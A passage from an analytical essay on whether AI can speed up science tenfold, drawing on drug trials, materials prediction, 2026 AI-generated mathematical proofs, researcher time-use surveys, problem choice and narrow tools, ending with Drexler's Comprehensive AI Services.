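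Rentosertib is a more informative case because AI helped to choose its target as well as design the molecule. Its Phase IIa trial was encouraging but so small that even the placebo group's average change in lung capacity was very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. The trial's investigators called the results on quality of life "largely inconclusive" and asked for longer trials with more varied patients. The current Phase III trial is longer and larger, but it also takes place only in China. If it succeeds, it will show that AI can help find a new target that leads to an effective drug, but not how often that happens.

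### Predicted crystals

Materials research has no equivalent of a clinical trial, so one might expect a successful prediction to reach practical use sooner. The largest test of this idea so far is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new stable crystals. It proposes variations on known structures and uses a neural network to predict their energy. Quantum-mechanical calculations then check the most promising candidates, and the network learns from the results. A crystal counts as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking down into other known compounds.

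*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that its AI tool, GNoME, predicted to be stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 remained stable when the researchers also compared the new structures with one another. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are realistic, but those scientists did not need GNoME to make them. Although 736 is about 0.2% of 381,000, this is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

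Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had worked through such a list in 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. They chose the targets using stability data from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray evidence and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed that each element had its own positions.

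It is harder to show that a material is useful than that it can exist. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed GNoME's predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and others contained scarce radioactive elements. Merchant and colleagues did identify 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which might improve batteries. But a battery maker would also need to know whether a factory could produce the material in bulk, whether it would survive contact with the electrodes and how much it would cost, and none of this can be determined by calculating the energy of a perfect crystal.

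## Automated proof search in mathematics

Proving a theorem takes only people, computers and time to think, while a drug or a battery material also has to pass physical tests. If slow experiments were the main limit on AI's effect on research, a fast tool should speed up mathematics far more than medicine. In 2026 AI systems proved many famous conjectures, often with only a few hours of computing, so we can now see what slows research when almost no step requires an experiment.

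### How AlphaProof finds a proof

AlphaProof, the narrow tool that Hubert and colleagues describe, works inside Lean, a programming language in which every mathematical statement and proof step has an exact meaning. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the goal of showing that if whole numbers a and b are each twice a whole number, then a + b is too. A proof consists of instructions called tactics, which replace the goal with simpler ones. One tactic names the halves, so that a = 2r and b = 2s. Another proposes r + s as half of the sum, which leaves the goal 2r + 2s = 2(r + s). A standard algebra tactic proves this. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks every inference and accepts or rejects the proof.

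Harder theorems need long chains of tactics, with a huge number of choices at each step. AlphaProof's neural network takes the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how much work would remain after each one. A search procedure similar to those in chess and Go programs then explores the most promising chains. Whenever the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the network trains on that proof and gets better at suggesting tactics for the next problem.

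This kind of learning requires many formal problems, and translating problems into Lean by hand is slow. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions. The resulting training set contained about 80 million formal problems. Faulty translations did little harm because AlphaProof could train on any precise statement by trying to prove or disprove it. For an especially hard problem, the system generates variants and trains only on those and the original until it finds a proof.

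A proof that passes Lean's kernel establishes the formal statement, so AlphaProof can make millions of attempts without anyone having to read them. In drug development, by contrast, a molecule that passes an early laboratory test may still fail in patients.

AlphaProof and a separate system for geometry together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although people first translated the problems into Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver, a later dedicated prover, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. AxiomProver and Aristotle, another later dedicated prover, have also each written formal proofs for solutions to open research problems.

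### What the search leaves to people

A system like AlphaProof needs someone to give it a problem, and the choice of problem matters a great deal. Quanta Magazine (2026) observed in August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come on problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left thousands of them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argues that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question. After OpenAI announced those ten results, people found that two earlier models could prove at least one of them. Knowing that a solution is within reach is a useful hint, and the earlier models might not have succeeded without it. Still, it seems that existing models could have produced some proofs before anyone asked for them.

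Someone must also state the problem correctly, because a mistake in the formal statement can make a valid proof worthless. The invariant subspace problem, for example, concerns Hilbert spaces, which have both lengths and angles and are often infinite-dimensional. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on such a space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Mathematicians had already found operators with no such subspace on Banach spaces, a wider class that need not have angles. In December 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof that the answer is also no for Hilbert spaces. If the formal statement had been about Banach spaces instead, the proof would only have established the earlier result again. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the formal statement matches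 the original question.

A formal proof can also cover less than its accompanying papers. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the six papers state that there are infinitely many.

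Short formal statements are easier to check, but they depend on existing definitions. The Lean statement of one 2026 result about prime numbers takes only nine lines because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already defines the function it concerns. Finding new definitions is a larger task. A good concept may make hundreds of later problems easier, but AlphaProof learns only from proving the statement it is given, so its training doesn't reward finding such concepts.

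AI is taking over some of this work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to translate proofs into formal language was changing mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which algorithms, with little human help, formulated a conjecture as well as proving it and verifying the proof.

### Which systems found the 2026 proofs

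On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, along with results on 371 other open problems. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. It implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for doing so probably doesn't exist (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). People at OpenAI chose about 4,000 problems for the model to try, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model that the company also evaluates on other sciences. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI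 agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

Later that month OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof alongside results in computational complexity and quantum physics, which suggests that the proof came from a general model rather than a dedicated prover. Anthropic credits its invariant subspace proof to an internal version of Claude, its family of general models. It is less clear how the companies came to try these two problems, but mathematicians had stated both decades earlier.

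Other major results also came from general models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, used the company's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI stressed that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a special procedure for searching proof strategies.

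The 2026 breakthroughs are therefore weak evidence of how much narrow component tools can achieve. If anything, they suggest that general training has overtaken specialised approaches. The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) acknowledges that language models can now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights.

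In OpenAI's October release, people supplied a problem and the model returned a proof, much as a proof-search tool would, except that the model could work from ordinary language and write a paper. The release is therefore useful evidence about how very fast proof search affects a field, whatever kind of AI does the searching, but it doesn't show a broadly capable agent carrying out research from start to finish.

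### What a proof now costs

OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly puts the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. The model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result including failures was about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

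Some results cost far more. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company began the work after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from their work. The computing bill may therefore leave out some of the work that went into choosing a promising approach.

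Some results were incomplete or incorrect. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics research. But people still needed to check the roughly 216 results without a complete formal proof.

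### The queue moves to the readers

The October release left mathematicians with 722 papers to read. If one specialist needed only a month to digest each paper, reading them all would take about 60 years. The day after the release, Aaronson noted that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for years and was better prepared than almost anyone to read the proof. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The proof cited earlier work without explaining why it applied and relied on a strange code unlike those that researchers had tried before. Yuen describes a similar experience with another paper in the collection in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. That paper explained routine material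 at length but introduced the crucial idea in passing, deep in the text. A Lean proof was available, but Yuen got no understanding from it.

OpenAI treats understanding a proof as separate work that comes after producing it. It described its late October manuscripts as "raw research data", asked outside experts to organise groups to study them, and had already promised to fund workshops on major results produced by AI.

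### Theorems or understanding

The size of the speedup depends on what counts as a finished result. In an invented example, a theorem takes 100 weeks: 5 to choose and state the problem, 75 to find a proof, and 20 for the talks, rewriting and simplification that let other mathematicians use the ideas. If the finished result is a proof, a system that finds it instantly cuts the work from 80 weeks to 5, a speedup of 16. If the finished result is a theorem that people understand, the same system cuts the work from 100 weeks to 25, a speedup of 4. The system therefore passes the tenfold threshold only if a proof counts as the finished result.

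Even the lower figure could be too high, because people learn a lot while they look for a proof. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. The attempt failed, but it led Gowers to a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which made later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand. If an AI system finds the proof, nobody gains this experience. If the explaining stage then took 45 weeks instead of 20, the speedup would be only 2.

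AI might also shorten the explanation stage. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what a key part of the Unique Games proof achieved, and the model assembled an answer from statements scattered across the paper. A tenfold speedup in producing theorems that people understand would require AI to cut explanation from 20 weeks to 5, assuming that people still spent 5 weeks on the problem itself.

How long people need to understand a machine's proof depends heavily on the proof. The Lean files for the invariant subspace result contain only 3,753 lines, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation of the construction. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. After OpenAI's unit-distance result, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, and others substantially improved the result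 within weeks. People can sometimes understand a machine's proof quickly, but mathematicians had a strong reason to study such famous results first, and less prominent papers may wait much longer for a reader.

### The medallists' declaration and its critics

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems. But they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them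 from a textbook. The signatories fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers would break this process. Students might also lose the problems on which they now learn to do research.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces the declaration's view of mathematics to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Collas argues that proofs were always a by-product of the work and that the profession had begun to mistake them for its main product long before AI.

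Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, agrees with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. Gowers thinks mathematicians range from those who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding. Neither aim is wrong. If Gowers is right, there is no single correct measure of output, and both speedups in the example, 16 and 4, are real.

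Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a stronger objection in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Formally verified machine proofs would give mathematicians more such theorems to build on, and people could choose which ones were worth understanding.

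The October release offers some support for the idea that theorems can accumulate before people understand them. Leech and colleagues note that four of its other papers cite its result on the Riemann zeta function. Relying on results is riskier when nobody has checked them. The release's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, for example, depends on two other new results that were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Verifying results in Lean would remove most of that risk.

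Nguyen's argument is most convincing when people need only to know that a statement is true. But many of the new theorems have little direct use. OpenAI's October method for multiplying large numbers takes fewer steps than experts had thought possible, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. OpenAI's algorithm for building quantum operations depends on a component that the paper doesn't show how to construct efficiently. Much of the value of such results is in the ideas behind them, which people can't use until they understand them.

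M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters most but blames mathematical institutions as well as AI companies. Universities already judge researchers by their publication lists, so they have little reason to complain when machines become very efficient at producing papers. Doğan also questions whether AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics.

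That assumption also matters if we count only theorems. The 2026 systems worked through a stock of precisely stated problems that people had built up over decades. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results included 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. If people would otherwise have solved at most nine of those in a year, that release alone was enough for a tenfold rise. But a field can't sustain such a rate for long without new problems of similar quality. If those come mainly from people who understand the old solutions, slow understanding will eventually slow the output of theorems too.

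## How large the remaining steps are

Much of the time in drug development goes to trials in patients, and progress in mathematics increasingly depends on how quickly people can read new proofs. Nobody seems to have timed a large sample of projects step by step across science as a whole, so estimates of how long the remaining steps take rely mostly on surveys of how researchers spend their working hours.

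### Hours spent on research and on its requirements

The most detailed breakdown comes from the *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014), which asked 13,453 principal investigators (the researchers who lead funded projects) at American universities how they had divided their time on federally funded work in the 2010–11 academic year. The table gives the ceiling on speedup that each share implies.

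| Activity | Share of time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% | 2.36 |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% | 1.18 |
| Administration after an award | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Progress and final reports | 7.6% | 1.08 |
| Administration before an award | 5.7% | 1.06 |
| Everything except active research | 42.3% | 1.73 |

"Active research" includes reading, designing studies, running experiments, analysing data and publishing the results. Administration before an award means applying for approvals and drafting protocols. After an award, it means buying equipment, managing staff and budgets, and complying with regulations. If AI did all the active research instantly, an investigator could finish at most 2.4 times as many projects, because the administration for each one would remain.

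By 2018, the share of research time spent on such requirements had risen to 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, according to slides from the National Academies. That lowers the maximum overall speedup from faster active research to about 2.3 times.

These figures are investigators' own estimates, and only about a quarter of those invited to the 2012 survey answered it. The organiser, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, works to reduce the paperwork on federal grants, so people with strong complaints may have been more likely to respond. A 2005 survey gave almost the same total, but it could have had the same bias. Some proposal writing is also research, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge, because a team has to plan an experiment before describing it to a grant committee. If half the time spent on proposals counts as experiment design, the requirements fall to about 35% of the total and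 the ceiling for active research rises to 2.9.

A later survey gives a higher ceiling. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,357 professors in all fields at about 150 American universities between October 2022 and March 2023. The professors expected to work 49 hours a week over the next five years and to spend 37% of that time on research, 27% on teaching, 16% on administration, 9% on fundraising, and the rest on clinical and other work. Only 3.3% of those invited completed the survey. Respondents had similar publication and grant records to other professors, but medical schools were underrepresented.

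Teaching takes three times as many hours as fundraising, but only fundraising holds up a project. A project can't start without money, whereas a professor who teaches 13 hours a week loses the same time with or without a new tool. If we count only research and fundraising, fundraising takes a fifth of the hours, so instant research would speed up projects by at most about 5 times. This limit is twice the one from the 2012 survey, probably because many professors counted the work of running a grant as research or general administration.

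The maximum speedup also depends on the sample. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) looks only at professors who spend some time on fundraising. These professors expected to spend about 7 hours a week on fundraising and 20 on research, which lowers the maximum speedup from instant research to about 3.9 times.

AI could also speed up research by taking over professors' teaching and administration. Professors who moved all of those hours into research and fundraising would spend 1.9 times as much time on them. Some of this shift may be undesirable, since students benefit from teaching and some will become researchers. Myers and colleagues find that increases in other duties can account for about 80% of the decline in professors' research and fundraising time in the first ten years after tenure.

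### Hours are not the same as waiting time

All these ceilings are based on the working hours of senior academics. Students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians do many of the experiments, so paperwork probably takes up a smaller share of a whole project than of a professor's week, and laboratory work a larger share. The surveys also leave out time when nobody is working, such as most of the months it takes to grow a colony of mice.

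Blekhman puts the wait between submitting a grant proposal and receiving the award at 12 to 18 months. Writing the proposal takes much less time, so making that step instant would hardly shorten the project. If the grant then pays for three years of work, the wait is between a quarter and a third of the total, so making all of that work instant would speed up the whole project by a factor of only three or four.

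Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* lists grant proposals among the tasks that researchers now give to AI agents, which complete them in minutes instead of hours or days. This saves each applicant some time, but if applicants respond by submitting twice as many proposals and the budget stays the same, the share that win funding falls by half and reviewers have twice as much to read.

The wait matters less to a laboratory that has other funded projects. A new laboratory waiting for its first large grant may have no other project to work on.

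### Differences between fields and between ways of dividing the work

Requirements take up more time in some kinds of research than in others. In the 2012 survey, the 6% of investigators who had few administrative duties beyond proposals and reports lost an estimated 31% of their research time to requirements. The quarter with the heaviest load lost about 46%. If active research became instant, the first group could therefore speed up by a factor of at most 3.2 and the second by at most 2.2, which is a fairly narrow range. In the 2018 survey, requirements were also heavier outside physics and mathematics.

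Research on animals and people needs extra approvals. Only a quarter of the investigators in the 2012 survey worked with animals, but almost 80% of those said that the rules on animal care took substantial time away from research. The figure for research on human subjects was about 70%. "Substantial" is a loose term here, because it includes everyone who answered "some".

Fields differ much more in how long experiments take. Clinical trials dominate the schedule for a new drug, while a proof in pure mathematics needs no experiment. Surveys that count both kinds of work as "active research" can't show this difference. An instant data analysis tool might remove most of the work from one project and almost none from another, even if both investigators report spending 58% of their time on active research.

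A ceiling also depends on how finely we divide the work. Suppose active research consists of five equal parts: reading, design, experiments, analysis and writing. Each then takes about 11.5% of the investigator's time, and a tool that makes one of them instant has a ceiling of only 1.13. Five such tools, one for each part, together have the same ceiling as before, 2.36. Dividing "experiments" further into preparation, measurement and cleaning up would lower the ceiling again for a tool that handles only one of those steps, even though the laboratory work would be the same.

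The surveys give a rough idea of how large some of the remaining steps are. Paperwork and fundraising take between a fifth and two-fifths of the time American academics spend on their projects. The rest goes to choosing problems, designing experiments and carrying them out, along with reading, analysis and writing. The surveys don't give separate figures for design or experiments.

### What researchers say AI has changed

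More recent surveys include direct questions about AI. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) present the September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included the survey of 637 researchers. They also analysed about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and sorted the uses of AI by scientific task. Researchers used Gemini mostly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and used specialised models to make predictions and to generate and classify data.

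Codreanu and colleagues conclude that specialised and general AI models are complements. The usage data show that researchers use them for different tasks, but not how much a better specialised model would raise the value of a better general one. We therefore can't tell from the data how strongly research tasks limit one another.

Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. If they worked 49-hour weeks, like the professors in the earlier survey, they now do what would have taken 56 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.14. Checking the AI's output may reduce this. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on such checks. If the seven hours don't already allow for that, losing a quarter of them would lower the speedup to 1.11.

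Some 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering, according to Gamble. In these fields, checking an AI prediction may mean doing the experiment the prediction was meant to replace.

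All of this is self-reported, and Google sells AI tools to the people it is studying. The researchers came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and nearly half used it intensively. These are good reasons to doubt the time savings especially. The growing backlog is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to Google. But Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine how good the untested hypotheses were, and if they are poor, the backlog is not much of a bottleneck.

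OpenAI, which also sells AI to scientists, has published similar research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had signed up for a research version of ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

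The company also surveyed 251 of these scientists. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that they thought AI made them almost twice as fast at research tasks. They estimated that coding would take nearly three times as long without it, and developing ideas twice as long. About 45% said that having to check or correct its answers limited its value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts may be worse.

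AI can double the speed of some tasks while speeding up the whole week's work much less. If AI halves the time some tasks take and saves seven hours a week, those tasks would take 14 hours without it, a quarter of the 56 hours that the whole week's work would take. Making them instant would raise the overall speedup from 1.14 to only 1.33. This is only a rough guide because it combines estimates from two different groups of scientists. It also covers only the tasks for which scientists use AI today, and the limit rises whenever they find a use for it in another part of their work.

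### Why time is a poor measure of problem choice

None of these surveys records how long researchers spend choosing problems. This is hard to time because it happens while they read, talk to colleagues and think about why the last experiment failed. Even an exact figure would understate how much the choice matters, since a laboratory may spend a week choosing a problem and three years working on it, and the choice limits what those three years can be worth.

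Suppose a laboratory takes 100 weeks to complete a project: 5 to choose it, 15 to get money and approvals, and 80 to carry it out. The laboratory has ten possible projects that look equally promising. Nine would each produce a result worth 1 unit, and the tenth would produce a result worth 91. If the laboratory picks at random, it gets an average of 10 units every 100 weeks.

If a tool carried out projects instantly, each would take 20 weeks and the laboratory would average 50 units every 100 weeks. This fivefold improvement is the most that carrying out projects faster can achieve. A method that always finds the best project gives 91 units every 100 weeks, a 9.1-fold improvement, without speeding up the experiments. If the method adds 20 weeks of study to each project, the improvement is still 7.6-fold. Even a method that finds the best project only 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one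 of the nine poor ones, gives a 5.5-fold improvement.

In this example, choosing takes up 5% of the time, so Amdahl's formula correctly limits the speedup from faster choosing to a factor of 1.05. But the formula leaves out the value of the result, which better choices improve.

The example assumes that one project is worth far more than the others. If the ten projects were worth between 8 and 12 units, with an average of 10, perfect choice would improve results by a factor of only 1.2. The example also assumes that the laboratory gets a new list of ten each time. If it worked through the same list, it would eventually reach the best project anyway, and better choice would only get it there sooner. Finally, someone must be able to recognise the best project in advance. AstraZeneca's experience with stricter checks on its drug targets suggests that better choice can help a lot in some fields,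 but a drug company has a clearer idea of what counts as success than a laboratory doing basic research.

Choosing projects well matters most when they are slow or expensive to carry out. If projects needed no time, money or approvals, the laboratory could run all ten and would hardly need to choose. But AI is reducing the effort needed to generate ideas faster than the effort needed to run experiments. R&D World reports that Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, thinks the constraint is beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which to run.

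The growing backlog in the Google survey fits this view. Suppose a laboratory can test five ideas a year and its list grows from ten to a hundred. The top five of a hundred should be better than the top five of ten, but the longer list helps only if somebody can pick out the better ideas more reliably than chance. Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but says the hard part is deciding how to weigh these against each other. For example, an easy test of a small idea and an expensive test of an important one may get the same total score.

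### Whether AI changes which problems people choose

Scientists already use AI to help choose problems. More than two-thirds of those in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a research direction often asked it to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied their own idea and asked it to improve or assess the idea. Liao says it is still unclear how many of the AI's ideas end up in published papers.

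The science integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that this use of AI will concentrate research on the same popular topics. The Google survey provides mixed evidence on this concern. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, but most said that it gave them more access to ideas from other disciplines and broadened research agendas. Both could be true if scientists read more widely but still choose the projects most likely to work.

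In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower and moved towards areas with plentiful data. Most of this research predates modern chatbots, so it mainly reflects the use of AI to analyse data.

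The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists whose fields already have large datasets have more reason to use AI, and those who already publish a lot may have more money to spend on it. A 5% difference is also small compared with the gains that scientists report from AI, though it could matter more if the missing topics include unusually valuable ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that the range of ideas in 39 million papers narrowed after ChatGPT's release. This evidence is closer to how scientists use AI now, but other changes in science over the same years could have contributed.

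AlphaFold2 provides a more direct test, but studies disagree about whether it moved structural biologists towards unfamiliar proteins. A tool can draw researchers towards the areas where it works best, and it can also make neglected areas easier to enter.

Scientists were under pressure to choose safe projects long before they had AI tools. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 69% of scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. AI could strengthen this pressure by speeding up some of the quick projects.

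Suppose a project on an unfamiliar topic is worth 10 units, one on a topic with plentiful data is worth 4, and each takes 100 weeks and leads to one paper. A tool then halves the time for the data-rich project but doesn't help with the other. A laboratory that switches to the data-rich topic now publishes two papers in 100 weeks instead of one. This doubles its paper count, a measure that universities and funders often use, but lowers the value of its research from 10 units to 8. If each data-rich project had been worth 6 units, the value would have risen to 12, a gain of a fifth. In both cases, a study that counted papers would report a speedup of 2.

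## Whether narrow tools and human researchers can cover the remaining steps

A laboratory that wants to work ten times as fast has options besides a broadly capable agent. It can use a separate narrow tool for each step, predict experimental results instead of measuring them, or add people and equipment where the work is slow. Regulators and funders can also change their rules. Premise 6 of the argument for agents holds only if these options can't speed up the remaining steps enough.

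### A separate tool for each step

Developers have built tools for most parts of the research process. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists many of them, including PersonaFlow for generating ideas, CoQuest for composing research questions, SLR Helper for literature reviews and ScienceDB AI for finding data. The list doesn't show how much faster each tool makes its task. In Jones's model, even perfect tools would have to take over about half of the tasks people now do before progress became ten times as fast.

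Suppose a 100-week project consists of 20 steps of five weeks each, and a different tool makes each step ten times as fast. The tools finish their work in 10 weeks. But if a person needs a day at each of the 19 handoffs to check one tool's output and prepare the next tool's input, the project takes almost 14 weeks and the overall speedup falls to 7.2. The tools would have to make each step 16 times as fast to restore the tenfold speedup. If each handoff took three days, even instant tools could not give a tenfold speedup.

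Broader tools need fewer handoffs. Five tools that covered four steps each would need only four handoffs. At three days each, these would take 2.4 weeks, and tools 13 times as fast would be enough. Developers therefore have a reason to make tools broader even if nobody wants an agent.

### Predicting results instead of measuring them

If experiments take 40% of a project's time, replacing all of them with instant predictions makes the project only 1.7 times as fast. Even if experiments take 95% of the time, predictions would have to replace about 95% of them to make the project ten times as fast.

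The predictions must also be very accurate. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 experiments would succeed, so a laboratory choosing at random runs 20 for each success. A tool recommends 90% of the experiments that would succeed, but also 10% of those that would fail. It therefore recommends 14 out of 100, of which 4.5 succeed on average. A laboratory using the tool runs about three experiments per success, a 6.4-fold improvement. For a tenfold improvement, the tool would have to recommend fewer than 5% of the failures.

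"Success" here must mean the outcome that matters, so a tool that predicts that outcome poorly would save less than this. Researchers must also trust the predictions enough to skip the experiments. Structural biologists still solve as many structures by experiment as they did before AlphaFold2.

### More people, money and equipment

Money can increase the number of projects more easily than it can shorten any one of them. If tools halved the cost of each project, running ten times as many would take five times the present budget. This assumes that the extra projects are as good as the existing ones and that salaries and equipment prices don't rise when every laboratory tries to expand. Training the extra scientists would also take years.

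Enrolling patients took nine of the roughly 14 months of rentosertib's phase IIa trial. If more sites had cut enrolment to one month, the trial would have taken about six months, a 2.3-fold speedup. Most of those six months would have been treatment and follow-up, which more staff can't shorten.

### Faster approvals and trials

Reform can remove delays that have little to do with how fast people work. In insitro's breakdown of the 108 months from choosing a candidate drug to launching it, instant regulatory review would make the whole process 1.17 times as fast. Removing everything except the 54 months of treating and observing patients would double the speed. A tenfold speedup would leave less than 11 months, so treatment and observation would have to shrink by at least 80% even if everything else took no time.

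Regulators could make trials shorter by accepting an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer, though early signs can mislead. Regulators could also approve drugs before phase III. On Eli Lilly's figures, this would save 2.5 years out of 13.5, a 1.2x speedup. But 30% of the drugs that now enter phase III fail there, and many of those would reach the market.

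Laboratory research has more room for improvement. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. A structure tool cuts its step from 20 weeks to one, other tools cut analysis and writing from 30 to three, better predictions and extra equipment cut experiments from 40 to four, and an ethics committee decides in one week instead of 10. The project then takes nine weeks, an elevenfold speedup without a broadly capable agent. But each of these improvements is very large, and for the project to stay ten times as fast, people can take only one week to decide what to do with the results.

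### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a way for specialised systems to provide general capability. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service, for instance, takes a text, returns it in another language and stops. It may use very broad knowledge, but it does not plan beyond that text. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. Together, they could eventually do whatever a general agent could.

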